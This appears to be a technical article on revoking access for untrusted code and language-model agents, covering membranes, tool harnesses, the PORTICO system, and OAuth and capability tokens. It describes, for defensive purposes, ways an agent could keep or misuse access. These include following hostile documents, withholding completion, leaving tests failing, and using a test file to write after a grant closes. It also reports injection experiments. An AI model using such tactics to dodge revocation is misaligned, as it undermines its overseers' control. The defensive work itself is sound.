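`makeMembrane` never copies anything to its shadows, so a frozen repository looks unfrozen to Worker. If Worker assigns a new value to one of the wrapper's properties, the value ends up on the shadow and the repository doesn't change. A complete membrane has to handle every operation that JavaScript can apply to an object, such as assigning, deleting and listing properties. There were fifteen of these operations in Van Cutsem and Miller's 2012 design.

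When a handler has no function for an operation, JavaScript performs the operation on the target instead. If the target is the real object, a programmer who forgets one of the fifteen functions will expose it. If the target is an empty shadow, the same mistake produces a wrong answer but doesn't expose the real object. This seems at least as good a reason for using shadows as frozen properties are. Shadows do take more work, because the programmer has to write every function. A contributor to *Help wanted* explains that none of the default behavior is correct once a shadow is the target.

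Van Cutsem and Miller show how to avoid repeating the revocation check in every handler function. JavaScript looks up a function in the handler before each intercepted operation. If the handler is itself a proxy, a single `get` function runs at every lookup and can check whether access has been revoked. Even operations the programmer overlooked will then fail after revocation.

### Proofs and their assumptions

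Murray tested the membrane pattern with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. He described each object as a process in CSP, a mathematical notation for systems whose parts run at the same time. In his model, Alice holds a membrane around Bob, and Bob holds a reference to Carol. Murray let all three send any message they could and pass on any reference they had obtained, so the results don't depend on the objects behaving well.

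He compared two settings. In the first, modeled on programming languages such as Caja, a restricted form of JavaScript, only one object runs at a time. In the second, modeled on operating systems such as seL4, all objects run at once. Alice never obtained a direct reference to Bob or Carol in either setting.

Murray then added a switch and checked whether the membrane could still forward a call after the revoker had finished. It couldn't in the one-at-a-time setting. In the operating-system setting, the checker found this sequence:

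1. Alice calls the membrane.
2. The membrane reads the switch and finds it on.
3. The revoker turns the switch off and reports that it has finished.
4. The membrane forwards Alice's call to Bob.

The sequence can't occur in `makeMembrane`, because JavaScript runs the code from the check to the start of the forwarded call without interruption. It could occur if a programmer inserted a pause between the two, for example to ask another service whether to allow the call, or if Parent ran the membrane as a separate process that handled several requests at once.

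*Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) verifies a caretaker that avoids this race. It uses a lock, which only one piece of code can hold at a time. Each call takes the lock, checks the switch, runs to completion and releases the lock. The revoker needs the same lock, so it can't report success while a call is still running. But only one call can run at a time, and a call that never finishes prevents revocation. Parent would need a time limit on each call before using this design for an agent it doesn't trust.

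Their proof covers any number of objects and calls, and the proof assistant Coq checked every step. It relies on low values, from which no code can extract a direct reference to private state. They prove that if trusted code gives untrusted code only low values, the untrusted code cannot break the conditions that the trusted code maintains.

For the caretaker, the grantor chooses a condition that must hold whenever access is on. For example, Parent might require that the main branch has a passing set of tests. Parent must establish the condition before switching access on, and every function behind the caretaker must preserve it. While access is off, Parent can break the condition, for instance to reorganize the branch, because Worker can't see or change anything. The proof also requires every function behind the caretaker to return a low value. `getBranch` doesn't, so the proof would not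 apply to the leaking caretaker.

Swasey and colleagues verify the membrane separately. They start with two functions, one that makes a private memory location safe to send out and one that converts it back. The membrane applies these functions to everything inside a value. It converts both halves of a pair. For a function, it returns a new function that converts the argument on the way in and the result on the way out. They prove that if the two starting functions are correct for single locations, the membrane is correct for all values.

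This membrane has no switch, so the proof shows that wrapping is complete but doesn't address revocation. One version has a lookup table, but Swasey and colleagues don't prove that wrapping a location twice gives the same result. Murray's check includes the switch, but only for a fixed set of objects, and it treats all the wrappers in a membrane as one object. His model also can't represent a call that enters the membrane while an earlier call is still in progress, as would happen if the repository called `onTested` before `commit` returned. These results give good reason to trust the design, but they don't establish that a particular JavaScript membrane, with its tables, shadows and switch, is correct.

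### Where membranes leak

Murray's objects can only call one another and return results. The small language that Swasey and colleagues use has functions and changeable memory, but no exceptions, no promises and no built-in objects that a program can modify. JavaScript has all three, and an object can cross the membrane through any of them without a wrapper.

A function can also pass an object to its caller by throwing an exception. JavaScript allows a program to throw any object, and programmers often attach details to an error, such as the branch on which a commit failed. Miller's E code wraps arguments and results but not exceptions, so a direct translation into JavaScript would let the error, and the real branch attached to it, reach Worker. `makeMembrane` catches each exception and wraps it before throwing it again. It does this for property reads as well as calls, because reading a JavaScript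 property can run code that throws an error.

Promises create a similar but delayed problem. A promise is an object that stands for a result that isn't ready yet, such as a file the repository is still loading. If a membrane returns the promise unwrapped, the eventual result goes straight to Worker, even if Parent has revoked access by then. Programmers may handle promises as a special case by waiting for the result and wrapping it. They then also have to wrap the error if the promise fails, and check the switch again when the result arrives.

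`makeMembrane` treats a promise like any other object. When Worker waits for a wrapped promise, JavaScript calls the promise's `then` method through the membrane and supplies a function to receive the result. The membrane wraps that function as it crosses inward, so the result must pass through the wrapper, which checks the switch. If Parent has revoked access, the result doesn't arrive.

Worker's code then waits forever, because it receives no signal that the request has failed. On the repository's side, the failed delivery produces a rejected promise that no code handles. When this happens, current versions of Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside the browser, end the whole process by default. Parent should therefore test revocation both while a request is pending and between requests.

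Built-in objects are harder to deal with because they never cross the membrane. All the code in an ordinary JavaScript program shares the same standard objects, including those for arrays and promises, and can replace their methods. If Worker replaces a method that the repository later uses on its own data, the repository will pass that data directly to Worker's code. The membrane itself relies on standard methods such as `map`, which `makeMembrane` uses to convert arguments, so code that can change `map` can interfere with the wrapping.

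One defense is to freeze the standard objects before any untrusted code runs, and another is to give Worker its own set. Salesforce (2022) demonstrates ShadowRealm, a JavaScript feature then under development that runs code with a separate global object. In its example, the main program sets a global variable `bar` to 3 and passes in a function that multiplies a number by `bar`. The code inside sets its own `bar` to 0 and calls the function with 2. The result is 6 because the function still uses the main program's `bar`. Salesforce claims only "fewer issues" with components changing standard objects. Parent would still need a membrane for the objects it lends.

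Even with a membrane that has no leaks, Parent and Worker still share a process. If Worker's code enters an endless loop in a single-threaded program, Parent can never call `cutWorker`. Worker can also use up the process's memory. As with a caretaker, it is therefore safer to run Worker in a separate process, with the membrane at the connection between the two processes. Parent can then stop Worker's process if Worker doesn't respond, though Parent must guard against the race that Murray found.

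### Plain data crosses unwrapped

Miller's code passes data through unwrapped, with the comment "Data provides only irrevocable knowledge, so don't bother wrapping it." He explains that access to data depends on knowledge, not permission. A program that can work out a number has access to it, whether the number is 7 or somebody's private key.

Wrapping text would achieve very little. A useful wrapper would have to let Worker read the text, and Worker could then copy each character into a string of its own that has no connection to the membrane.

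For most text this doesn't matter. If Worker keeps the name `"main"` after the revocation, it can't use the name to commit anything, because it no longer has a working reference to the repository. But suppose the repository contains a configuration file with the password for the deployment service. Worker calls `readFile` while it has access, and the membrane correctly passes the text through. After the revocation, every wrapper that Worker holds throws an error, but Worker can still log in to the deployment service with the password.

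To keep this access revocable, Parent has to prevent the password from crossing. It can move the password from the repository into an object on the inside that has a `deploy` method. Worker gets a wrapper around that object, and the object uses the password on Worker's behalf. When Parent turns off the switch, Worker can't call `deploy` and has no password to use instead.

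## Revoking a language model's access to its tools

A harness is the software that carries out a language model's actions. When the model writes a tool call, such as `readFile` with the argument `README.md`, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe this arrangement as "the model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes".

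The natural place for a caretaker is therefore between the proposed call and the tool. When Worker proposes a deployment, the harness checks whether Parent's grant is still in force, and either runs the tool or returns an error. Telling Worker in its prompt to stop deploying does not revoke its access, because Worker may still deploy if a hostile document instructs it to. OWASP's security guidance *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers to enforce authorization in deterministic, auditable code and never to delegate it to the model.

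Tools usually return text too. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, every tool takes a name and an input and returns a string. Worker therefore can't receive a live branch object, but it can still receive a password or an access token as text, just as it can through a membrane.

### Keys in the prompt and handles on a server

The quickest way to give Worker access to GitHub is to paste an API key into its prompt. The key is a direct reference, and the model can repeat it anywhere. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists the places that may then hold a copy: the conversation history, logs, memory stores, code the model writes and error messages. Even if Parent switches off the harness's GitHub tool, the key still works from any computer until GitHub cancels it.

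Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, and their alternative is the company's own product, a vault that stores keys for agents. The agent's code names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the key to the outgoing request only if the request is to the host that the connector declares.

The vendor tested this with 16 probes from inside the environment where the agent's code runs. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code supplied no key, and three services that send back whatever they receive returned no key. All 16 probes gave the expected security result, but the test was small and the vendor was testing its own product. One connector didn't work because the vault put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address, but no key leaked.

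A vault lets Parent cut off access without touching the key, but it doesn't narrow that access. Kenney and colleagues rated the risk from a connector with excessive permissions at 20 out of 25 without the vault and 15 with it, based on their own judgment rather than measurement.

Anthropic moved credentials out of its model Claude's reach for a similar reason. Its hosted agents originally ran code written by Claude in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could get them just by persuading Claude to read its environment. Narrower tokens would have limited the damage, but Anthropic thought relying on them meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. Claude now calls tools through a proxy, which fetches the credential from a vault and makes the request.

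For Git, Anthropic uses the token to clone the repository when it sets up the environment, and configures the clone so that the agent can push and pull without handling the token. Anyone copying this approach should check whether the token is stored in the clone. Git normally records a remote repository's address in a file there, and if the address includes the token, Worker can read it.

Some credential may still have to be stored where the agent's code runs. OpenAI's developer documentation describes giving the program that runs there a separate key whose only permitted API action is connecting an environment.

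Parent can give Worker a handle instead of a key. A handle is a string that only the mediating server can resolve. The server keeps a table linking each handle to a resource, much as seL4 does for capabilities. Worker can copy the handle, but every copy stops working when Parent deletes the entry.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, now recommends handles for anything a server must remember between calls. In an example from *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), one tool creates a shopping basket and returns the string `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model passes back whenever it adds an item. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement lists as advantages that a model can see its handles, combine them and pass them on between steps. Worker can pass a handle to Helper just as easily.

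Alexander expects handles to turn up in chat logs and subagents' prompts, so he recommends that servers check the caller's identity along with the handle on every call. If a server can't identify callers, the handle is a bearer token, which gives access to anyone who presents it. He advises making such a handle too long to guess, with at least 128 random bits, and limiting its lifetime.

Checking the caller's identity may not distinguish Worker from Helper. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* suggests storing each handle under the ID of the authenticated user, which stops other users from using it. But if Worker and Helper act for the same user and Worker pastes a handle into Helper's prompt, Helper's calls with that handle will pass the check. To prevent this, the server has to identify the agent as well as the user.

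### One grant in PORTICO, from request to refusal

These arrangements let Parent revoke access but don't specify when, and a parent agent that has moved on to other work may never revoke it. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase to mean temporary access that outlasts its purpose. His system, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. It grants access for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends.

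PORTICO starts from a task contract, a file written before the run. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, the task is to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. The contract has four parts:

- **Initial access:** the API file, its test and the command that runs the test.
- **Access on request:** reading and writing `src/serialization.py`, and reading its test.
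- **Closing events:** the tests pass, the subtask is complete, or the current phase of work ends.
- **Prohibitions:** reading `notes/packaging.md`, changing `requirements.txt`, and contacting any network host.

The run then goes as follows:

| Step | What happens | How PORTICO responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task starts | Shows the model handles for the initial access |
| 2 | The model tries to read `notes/packaging.md` | Refuses |
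| 3 | The model requests access to `src/serialization.py` | Makes the grant and shows new handles on the next turn |
| 4 | The model reads and edits the file through the new handles | Permits both |
| 5 | The tests pass | Closes the grant and stops showing its handles |
| 6 | The model tries an old handle | Refuses it as stale |
| 7 | The model tries the packaging notes again | Refuses |

The request in step 3 only produces handles, such as `g0001:r1`, for the model to use on its next turn. It doesn't read or change the file. PORTICO's file tools act only through live handles, and PORTICO refuses any path from the model that doesn't match one. After step 5, the file's name is still in the model's context, but the model can't use it to open the file.

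PORTICO's records tie each handle to a task, a file, a permitted operation and an epoch, which is one period of access. When PORTICO closes a grant, the epoch ends and the handle never works again. If the model later needs the same file, a new grant creates a new handle. Restoring access therefore doesn't make old copies of the handle work again, whereas old copies of a reference to a caretaker would work again if Parent turned its switch back on.

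Before deciding on each call, PORTICO processes any closing events that have occurred. It then applies this test:

```text
allowed = no general prohibition applies
          AND the current phase permits the action
          AND (the action is part of the initial access
               OR the handle belongs to an open grant)
```

Closing a grant affects only the last line, so the model can still edit the API file after step 5. If Parent might want to withdraw some access partway through a task, the contract should make that access available on request instead of including it at the start.

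### Why the model can't declare itself finished

The model's request in step 3 led to a grant, but the reasons the model gave did not affect the decision. The request referred to a rule already in the contract, and PORTICO checked the file, the operation and the phase against that rule.

Closing a grant also requires evidence from outside the model. PORTICO accepts the result of a test that it launched itself, a change of phase or completed subtask reported by the workflow software, or a revocation from an authenticated person or policy system. One of these events is called `subgoal_complete`, but if the model writes that name in its output, PORTICO logs it as text and keeps the grant open.

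The model's words shouldn't open a grant, because the model reads files, bug reports and web pages that an attacker may have written. If a sentence from the model could open a grant, an attacker could put that sentence in a document and hope that the model repeats it. Zhou and Zhang likewise say that information can influence a decision without granting authority.

There is also a case for ignoring the model when it says it has finished, though it is less obvious because a false claim would only reduce the model's access. If access lasted until the model declared the work complete, a model under an attacker's influence could keep its access by never saying so. A mistaken declaration would also cut off unfinished work. Zhu and Cai recommend checking the state of the environment against the goal, since asking the model whether it succeeded only produces its opinion. Giving Worker a tool for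 surrendering access early would probably do little harm, provided the other closing events still applied.

The model also has some control over test results. Worker edits the code under test, so it can keep the grant open by leaving the code broken. It can do this only until the phase ends, and Parent could add a deadline.

Reopening access requires a new trusted event, such as human approval or a new subtask from the orchestrator, the component that assigns the work. In the running example, the orchestrator is Parent, which is also a language model. If Parent has read the same hostile document as Worker, its announcement of a new subtask is no more reliable than one from Worker. Parent should be able to revoke access at any time, but it seems safer to require approval from a person or ordinary software before Parent reopens anything sensitive.

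### The same system without revocation

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a version of PORTICO that never revokes. It starts with the same access and makes the same grants at the same turns. He then compared what happened when an agent tried to use its temporary access after the subtask had ended:

| Test | With revocation | Without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Late reads allowed, model runs | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
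| Late writes executed, fixed sequence of calls | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Late effects executed, scripted agent | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Late effects executed, model told to reuse its access | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the first test, both versions completed the task in all ten runs and stayed within the contract until the grant closed.

The second test is a deterministic conformance check that involves no model. A program requests access, uses the handle once, and tries to write through it after the grant has closed. The result shows that PORTICO follows its design in the six cases tested.

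The last two tests covered file writes, changes to Git's records and network requests to stand-in hosts, with two cases of each. The scripted agent followed a fixed sequence. In the final test, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B used a live handle once and then received a malicious instruction to reuse it. Santos-Grueiro doesn't offer these results as estimates of how often such attacks would succeed, because every case included an attempt at reuse.

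The ten model runs shouldn't count as ten independent samples. Santos-Grueiro set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next piece of text almost every time, and started repeated runs of a task from the same files. Agreement between these runs shows that the result is reproducible, but it is weak evidence of how PORTICO would perform on ten different tasks. A confidence interval that treated the runs as independent would therefore be misleading.

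Santos-Grueiro also tested PORTICO on 17 scenarios that put forbidden resources within the model's reach. With full access, the model broke the contract in every run. A static allowlist, which permits the same tools and paths for every task, reduced the rate to 82 percent, and a general-purpose sandbox reduced it to 86 percent. With PORTICO, there were no violations. The scorer used the same contracts as PORTICO, so this result shows that PORTICO enforced the contracts but not whether the contracts were right. For the late-use tests, Santos-Grueiro kept separate scoring files that PORTICO never read.

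A smaller trial used three tasks and three newer models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. None of them broke a contract under either version of PORTICO. GPT-5.5 and Claude completed all three tasks with or without revocation, and Gemini completed one of three either way. With full access, GPT-5.5 broke two of its three contracts, while the other two models broke none.

### What revocation costs

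Santos-Grueiro's second set of tests, Suite B, has 37 coding tasks, many of which need a file that the initial access doesn't cover. When he allowed no further grants, the model succeeded in 21 percent of runs. PORTICO's grants raised this to 87 percent, compared with 97 percent for the static allowlist. But the allowlist runs stayed within the contract only 92 percent of the time, while the PORTICO runs always did.

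Revocation alone doesn't explain this gap of ten percentage points. Santos-Grueiro attributes PORTICO's failures to grants that were too narrow, requests that the contract gave the model no way to make, overcautious blocking near hostile content, and erratic behavior by the model. Parent would face most of these problems with any narrow grant, even if it never revoked the grant. In another 14 tasks, which surrounded a legitimate goal with hostile or irrelevant material, PORTICO completed every run within the contract, whereas about 30 percent of runs under the other three arrangements went outside it.

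Tests on real Python projects such as Flask and Requests give a better idea of how much revocation itself reduces task success. In a supplementary set, Santos-Grueiro combined task contracts and different model setups into 42 test cases. PORTICO succeeded in 31, while a version that kept access open for the whole task succeeded in all 42. He attributes the difference to contracts that closed access too early or provided no trusted way to reopen it, and to models that didn't request a new grant.

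Revoking access doesn't always make a model complete fewer tasks. In the main test on real projects, PORTICO and the five alternatives, including full access, each completed all 14 tasks. None of them broke a contract, so this test also shows no safety benefit from revocation.

When access closes too early, Santos-Grueiro recommends adding a trusted event that can reopen it, or splitting the work into separate subtasks. If Worker has finished with the serialization file and a later test fails, the workflow could start a repair subtask with its own grant. The extra step adds a short delay, because the model can't use a new handle until its next turn. Even so, it is usually better to risk closing access too early than too late, because Parent will see that Worker's task is unfinished, but nothing draws attention to access left open.

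### Whether to hide revoked tools

After revoking access, the harness can leave a tool in the model's list and refuse calls to it, or remove it from the list. Removing it isn't enough on its own, because the model may remember the tool from earlier in the conversation and still call it. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also describes models calling tools that don't exist. If the harness removes the deployment tool from the list but still runs any call with the right name, Worker may deploy anyway.

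It remains uncertain whether hiding a tool helps when the harness already refuses calls to it. Santos-Grueiro tested this by comparing PORTICO with a setup that applied the same checks but showed the model a broad menu of possible actions. Over 20 runs of four tasks, neither let a forbidden action through, and each completed only five runs. PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden proposals and the broad menu setup blocked 84, but the whole difference came from runs that failed.

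A second comparison, on eight other tasks, gave the opposite result. PORTICO blocked 48 proposals, compared with 39 under the broad menu, and again no forbidden action occurred in either. Santos-Grueiro reasonably declines to draw a general conclusion about hiding.

There is better evidence that visible tools can affect a model's ordinary work. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gave six models 500 questions with and without a related but unnecessary tool. The tool reduced the share of questions they answered from 98.2 to 63.5 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, although the model called the tool in only 7.8 percent of trials. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) argues that showing tools before a task needs them can lead to wrong or premature calls, and recommends showing only the tools useful for the next step. Neither paper tested tools that a model had used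 and then lost, but both suggest that hiding revoked tools may help Worker concentrate on what it can still do.

Hiding a tool is now harder on an MCP server. Under the protocol's July 2026 revision, a server's list of tools may no longer vary between connections or change because of an earlier call, though it may still depend on the credentials sent with a request. Alexander's alternative is to list a tool for everyone and require a valid handle as one of its arguments. Parent would then revoke the handle and leave the tool visible. The harness can also filter the list before passing it to the model.

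Changing the list also has drawbacks. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog recommends that servers return tools in a consistent order, partly so that model providers can reuse work they have already done on the same prompt. Removing a tool changes the prompt, so the provider may have to redo that work. The revision also lets clients cache the list for a time set by the server, so a revoked tool may remain visible until the cached copy expires.

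Parent should therefore always refuse the call and treat hiding the tool as an optional improvement. Alexander warns that vague errors tend to make models retry or give up, so the error message should state that access has ended and whether Worker can ask for it again.

### What the monitor must get right

PORTICO's guarantees cover only calls that pass through it. If Worker has an ordinary terminal or an open network connection, it can reach the serialization file without a handle. PORTICO must also check the handle immediately before each action takes effect, or a call it permitted before the revocation may finish afterward.

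Shell commands are the hardest part because one command can do many things. PORTICO tries to identify the files a command uses, the hosts it contacts and its effects on installed packages and Git. It always refuses some commands, including `git push` and any that download a script and run it immediately. If it can't classify a command, it refuses or asks for explicit approval.

Even a correctly classified command may do more than its name suggests. In the timeout example, the contract lets the model edit the API test and run it. A test is a program, so the model could add a line that changes `src/serialization.py` and then run the test after the grant has closed. PORTICO would treat this as a permitted test run. Santos-Grueiro leaves such cases to a sandbox beneath PORTICO. The sandbox would have to block writes to that file once the grant ended, so its file permissions couldn't stay the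 same for the whole task.

The contract also has to be right. Santos-Grueiro tested this by altering the contract in the timeout example. Without the rule for requesting the serialization file, the model couldn't finish the task. When he moved the file into the initial access, there was no grant left to revoke. When the contract wrongly made the packaging notes available on request, PORTICO allowed the model to read them.

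Writing a contract for every task may take a lot of work. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates covered all 70 of his test tasks, and that templates recovered 35 of the 36 contract structures he held back to test them. He didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one. If Parent writes Worker's contract itself, it should do so before either agent reads any untrusted material, because PORTICO will enforce whatever the contract contains.

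## Revoking tokens that agents present to other services

Suppose Parent gives Worker an access token for the deployment service, and Worker sends it directly to that service with each request. Parent may have a caretaker in its own process, but switching the caretaker off doesn't stop Worker's requests, because they don't pass through it. The service, which may run on another company's computers, accepts any request with a valid token. Parent can end Worker's access only by keeping the token behind a server that Parent controls, or by getting the service to refuse the token.

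Many services use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. An authorization server, or issuer, gives the program an access token to send with its requests. The issuer may also give the program a refresh token, which is used only to get new access tokens. The issuer and the service that accepts the access tokens are often separate systems, so an access token may still work after the issuer revokes it.

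### Telling the issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), usually known as RFC 7009, defines the standard way to revoke a token. A program sends the token and its own credentials to the issuer. The issuer checks that it gave the token to that program, then invalidates it.

That check can prevent Parent from revoking Worker's token. If Worker has its own registration with the issuer, the issuer will refuse Parent's request even if Parent has a copy of the token. If the two share a registration, Parent can revoke the token only if it has a copy, because the request identifies a token and not an agent. The account owner may also be able to withdraw the whole grant in another way, which RFC 7009 allows but doesn't define.

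Parent should revoke the refresh token. If Parent revokes only the access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token valid, and Worker can use it to get another access token. Issuers must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. An issuer that supports both should also invalidate the related access tokens when Parent revokes the refresh token.

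The issuer returns the same success code whether it has just revoked a token or the token was never valid. This makes it safe to repeat a request, but if Parent sends a truncated copy of the token, it will get a success code while the real token keeps working. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, Parent has to assume that the token still exists and try again later.

### A gateway that keeps the token

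A gateway is a caretaker for network requests, like Anthropic's proxy and Corvic AI's vault. It keeps the real token and gives Worker a separate credential that only the gateway accepts. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement that hides OAuth tokens from agents and revokes access along a chain of agents.

When Parent revokes the grant at the gateway, Worker's next request fails, even if the service has no way to revoke tokens. But the gateway must be running for every call, and it stores many agents' tokens in one place, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. Like any caretaker, the gateway doesn't affect access that Worker has from elsewhere.

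### Checking with the issuer at each use

The service can instead ask the issuer about each token it receives, a process called introspection. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines the exchange. The service sends the token to the issuer along with its own credentials, and the issuer replies with an `active` field set to true or false. For an active token, the reply can also include the permitted operations and the expiry time.

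If Parent has revoked the token, the issuer replies `false`, and the service refuses the request. The issuer shouldn't give a reason, so the service can't tell Worker whether the token expired or Parent revoked it. Parent should therefore tell Worker separately that its access has ended.

Introspection adds a request to the issuer for every call. A service can reduce this load by saving the issuer's answer, but a revoked token will then keep working until the saved answer expires. If Worker makes a call every two seconds and the service saves answers for 30 seconds, up to 15 calls can succeed after a revocation. Richer notes that highly sensitive services can turn off this caching. That would suit the deployment service, where one unwanted call could change what runs on the public servers.

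### Short-lived tokens checked offline

Some tokens contain everything the service needs to decide whether to allow a request, including the permitted operations and an expiry time. The issuer signs the token, and the service checks the signature with the issuer's public key. This check is fast and doesn't require contacting the issuer, but it can't detect a revocation. Worker loses access only when the token expires and the issuer refuses to replace it.

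Suppose tokens last 15 minutes and Worker makes one call every two seconds. The issuer gives Worker a token at 12:00, and Parent revokes it a moment later. The service will accept the token until 12:15:

```text
15 minutes × 60 seconds ÷ 2 seconds per call = 450 calls
```

This is the most that Worker can make with that token. If Parent is equally likely to revoke at any point in the token's life, the average is 225.

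Token exchange, which lets a program trade one token for another, can raise the limit. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) uses it to get narrower tokens for subagents, and *OAuth Delegation Chain* (Liu, 2026) describes how the new token can record which agent acted for which. If Worker exchanges its token just before 12:15 for another that lasts 15 minutes, it can keep making calls until almost 12:30, or about 900 in total.

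The issuer should refuse this exchange, because it has a record of Parent's revocation of the original token. But the exchange may go through another organization's issuer, which checks only the signature and the expiry time. If Worker can then exchange the new token too, each exchange can add as many as 450 calls, with no fixed limit on the total.

The remedy is to cap the new token's expiry at that of the old one:

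```text
new expiry = the earlier of (now + 15 minutes) and (old token's expiry)
```

With the cap, a token that Worker gets at 12:14:59 lasts one second, and the limit is 450 calls again. The cap limits how long access lasts, but not how many agents use it. If Worker gives Helper a token and both make a call every two seconds, 900 calls can still reach the service by 12:15.

Parent could ask for one-minute tokens, which would reduce the limit to 30 calls per agent. Worker would then have to renew its token about 60 times an hour instead of four, and even a brief failure at the issuer would interrupt its work. For some operations, no practical lifetime is short enough, because Worker needs only one call to deploy a harmful change.

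### Tokens that a holder can narrow offline

With token exchange, Worker has to contact an issuer before it can give Helper a narrower token. Macaroons, Biscuit and UCAN let Worker make the narrower token itself.

Google researchers and academic colleagues introduced macaroons, as Birgisson, Politz and colleagues describe in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon contains an identifier and a list of conditions, called caveats. Its signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a code that others can't forge or reverse:

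```text
s0 = HMAC(secret key, identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository is website")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation is read")
```

Worker receives the identifier, the first caveat and `s1`. To restrict Helper to reading, Worker adds the second caveat, computes `s2`, and passes on everything except `s1`. Helper can add further caveats in the same way but can't remove one, because it can't work backward from `s2` to `s1`. The repository service has the secret key, so it can recompute the chain and compare the result with the signature it receives. To revoke the grant, the service can refuse the identifier, which is the same in both macaroons.

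Biscuit, a project of the Eclipse Foundation, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can check a token. The token's first block grants rights, and later blocks can only restrict them. For example, Worker could add a block that makes Helper's token expire in five minutes.

Each block's signature also serves as its revocation identifier. If the service refuses the first block's identifier, Worker and Helper both lose access, because both tokens contain that block. If it refuses only the identifier of the block that Worker added for Helper, Helper loses access but Worker keeps it. But Worker made that block offline, so Parent may not learn its identifier until Helper uses the token. Worker could also make Helper a new token with a different identifier. Unless Worker cooperates, Parent may have to cut off both agents to stop Helper.

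A Biscuit token can be sealed so that nobody can add blocks to it. Sealing Worker's token wouldn't prevent delegation, because Biscuit is a bearer token. Worker could still give Helper a copy, with all of Worker's rights.

UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Network) uses a chain of signed delegations, each from one named key holder to another. Parent signs a delegation to Worker, and Worker signs one to Helper. Helper signs each request with its own key and presents the chain as proof. Anyone who issued a delegation in the chain can revoke that delegation or any later one that depends on it. Parent can therefore revoke Worker's delegation to Helper without affecting Worker, which a chain of caretakers didn't allow. Parent can also give a monitoring program the right to revoke a particular delegation.

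UCAN revocations are permanent. If Parent revokes a delegation by mistake, it has to issue a new one, so services never have to work out whether a revocation or its cancellation came later. UCAN also recommends that a service accept a revocation before it has seen the delegation being revoked, because a malicious agent may hide its access until it wants to use it. Revoking one delegation doesn't affect any other chain that gives Helper the same access, which makes it harder to decide who should lose access.

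A service that works offline needs a list of what to refuse, whichever of the three kinds of token it accepts. Legant, a small software project that issues tokens for agents, publishes a signed list of revoked tokens that haven't yet expired. Services download the list at regular intervals and check each token against the copy in memory, so a revocation takes effect after at most one interval plus five seconds. If a service downloads the list every minute, Worker can make about 32 calls after a revocation, compared with 450 with a 15-minute expiry alone.

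Expiry dates also keep the list of revoked tokens short, because a service can delete an entry once the token would have expired anyway. UCAN recommends waiting a little longer in case the computers' clocks differ.

A revocation can fail because of how a service loads its list of revoked tokens. *Token revocation list*, in the documentation for the Warp 10 database, explains that Warp 10 scans a directory for changes every 60 seconds by default but reads each file only once, even if somebody edits it later. An administrator who adds Worker's token to an existing file may therefore believe the token no longer works, even though Warp 10 hasn't read the new entry.

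The table compares the four arrangements for an agent that makes one call every two seconds. It leaves out calls already in progress when Parent revokes access.

| Arrangement | What must be online for each call, besides the service | How long access can survive revocation | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding gateway | The gateway | It ends at once | 0 |
| Token checked with its issuer | The issuer, unless the service has a saved answer | Until the saved answer expires | 0, or 15 with answers saved for 30 seconds |
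| Short-lived token checked offline | Nothing, though renewal needs the issuer | Until the token expires | 450 with 15-minute tokens |
| Token narrowed offline, with a revocation list | Nothing, though updates need the list's publisher | Until the service loads the new list or the token expires | 30 with a list loaded every 60 seconds |

Parent can combine these arrangements. Worker might use short-lived tokens to read the repository, where a delay of a few minutes in revocation is tolerable, and a gateway to deploy.

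### Revoking a chain of agents

RFC 7009, published in 2013, covers revoking one token at a time. Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, argue that this isn't enough when agents create subagents and share access with them. An agent can't ask the issuer to revoke all of a subagent's tokens at once, and the tokens of any agents the subagent shared access with may remain valid after its own are revoked. Chen and Su also object that the success code doesn't show what the issuer revoked, and that the request has no place for a reason or the name of the person responsible.

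Their document is an Internet-Draft, a work-in-progress proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. The IETF's page lists the draft as an individual submission, not yet assigned to any of its publication streams, with an expiry date of 29 October 2026.

Chen and Su propose a new request that identifies an agent instead of a token. For Worker, it might look like this:

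```json
{
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:worker",
  "reason": {
    "code": "SECURITY_INCIDENT",
    "description": "Worker followed instructions in a hostile document"
  },
  "cascade_depth": -1
}
```

A depth of 0 revokes only Worker's access, while -1 also revokes the access of every agent below Worker. Optional fields can limit the revocation to some permissions or suspend an agent for a set number of seconds. Permanent revocation is still safer after a security incident. The issuer replies with a list of the agents it has cut off, the number of tokens revoked and any failures. Parent could use this reply to check whether the revocation included Helper.

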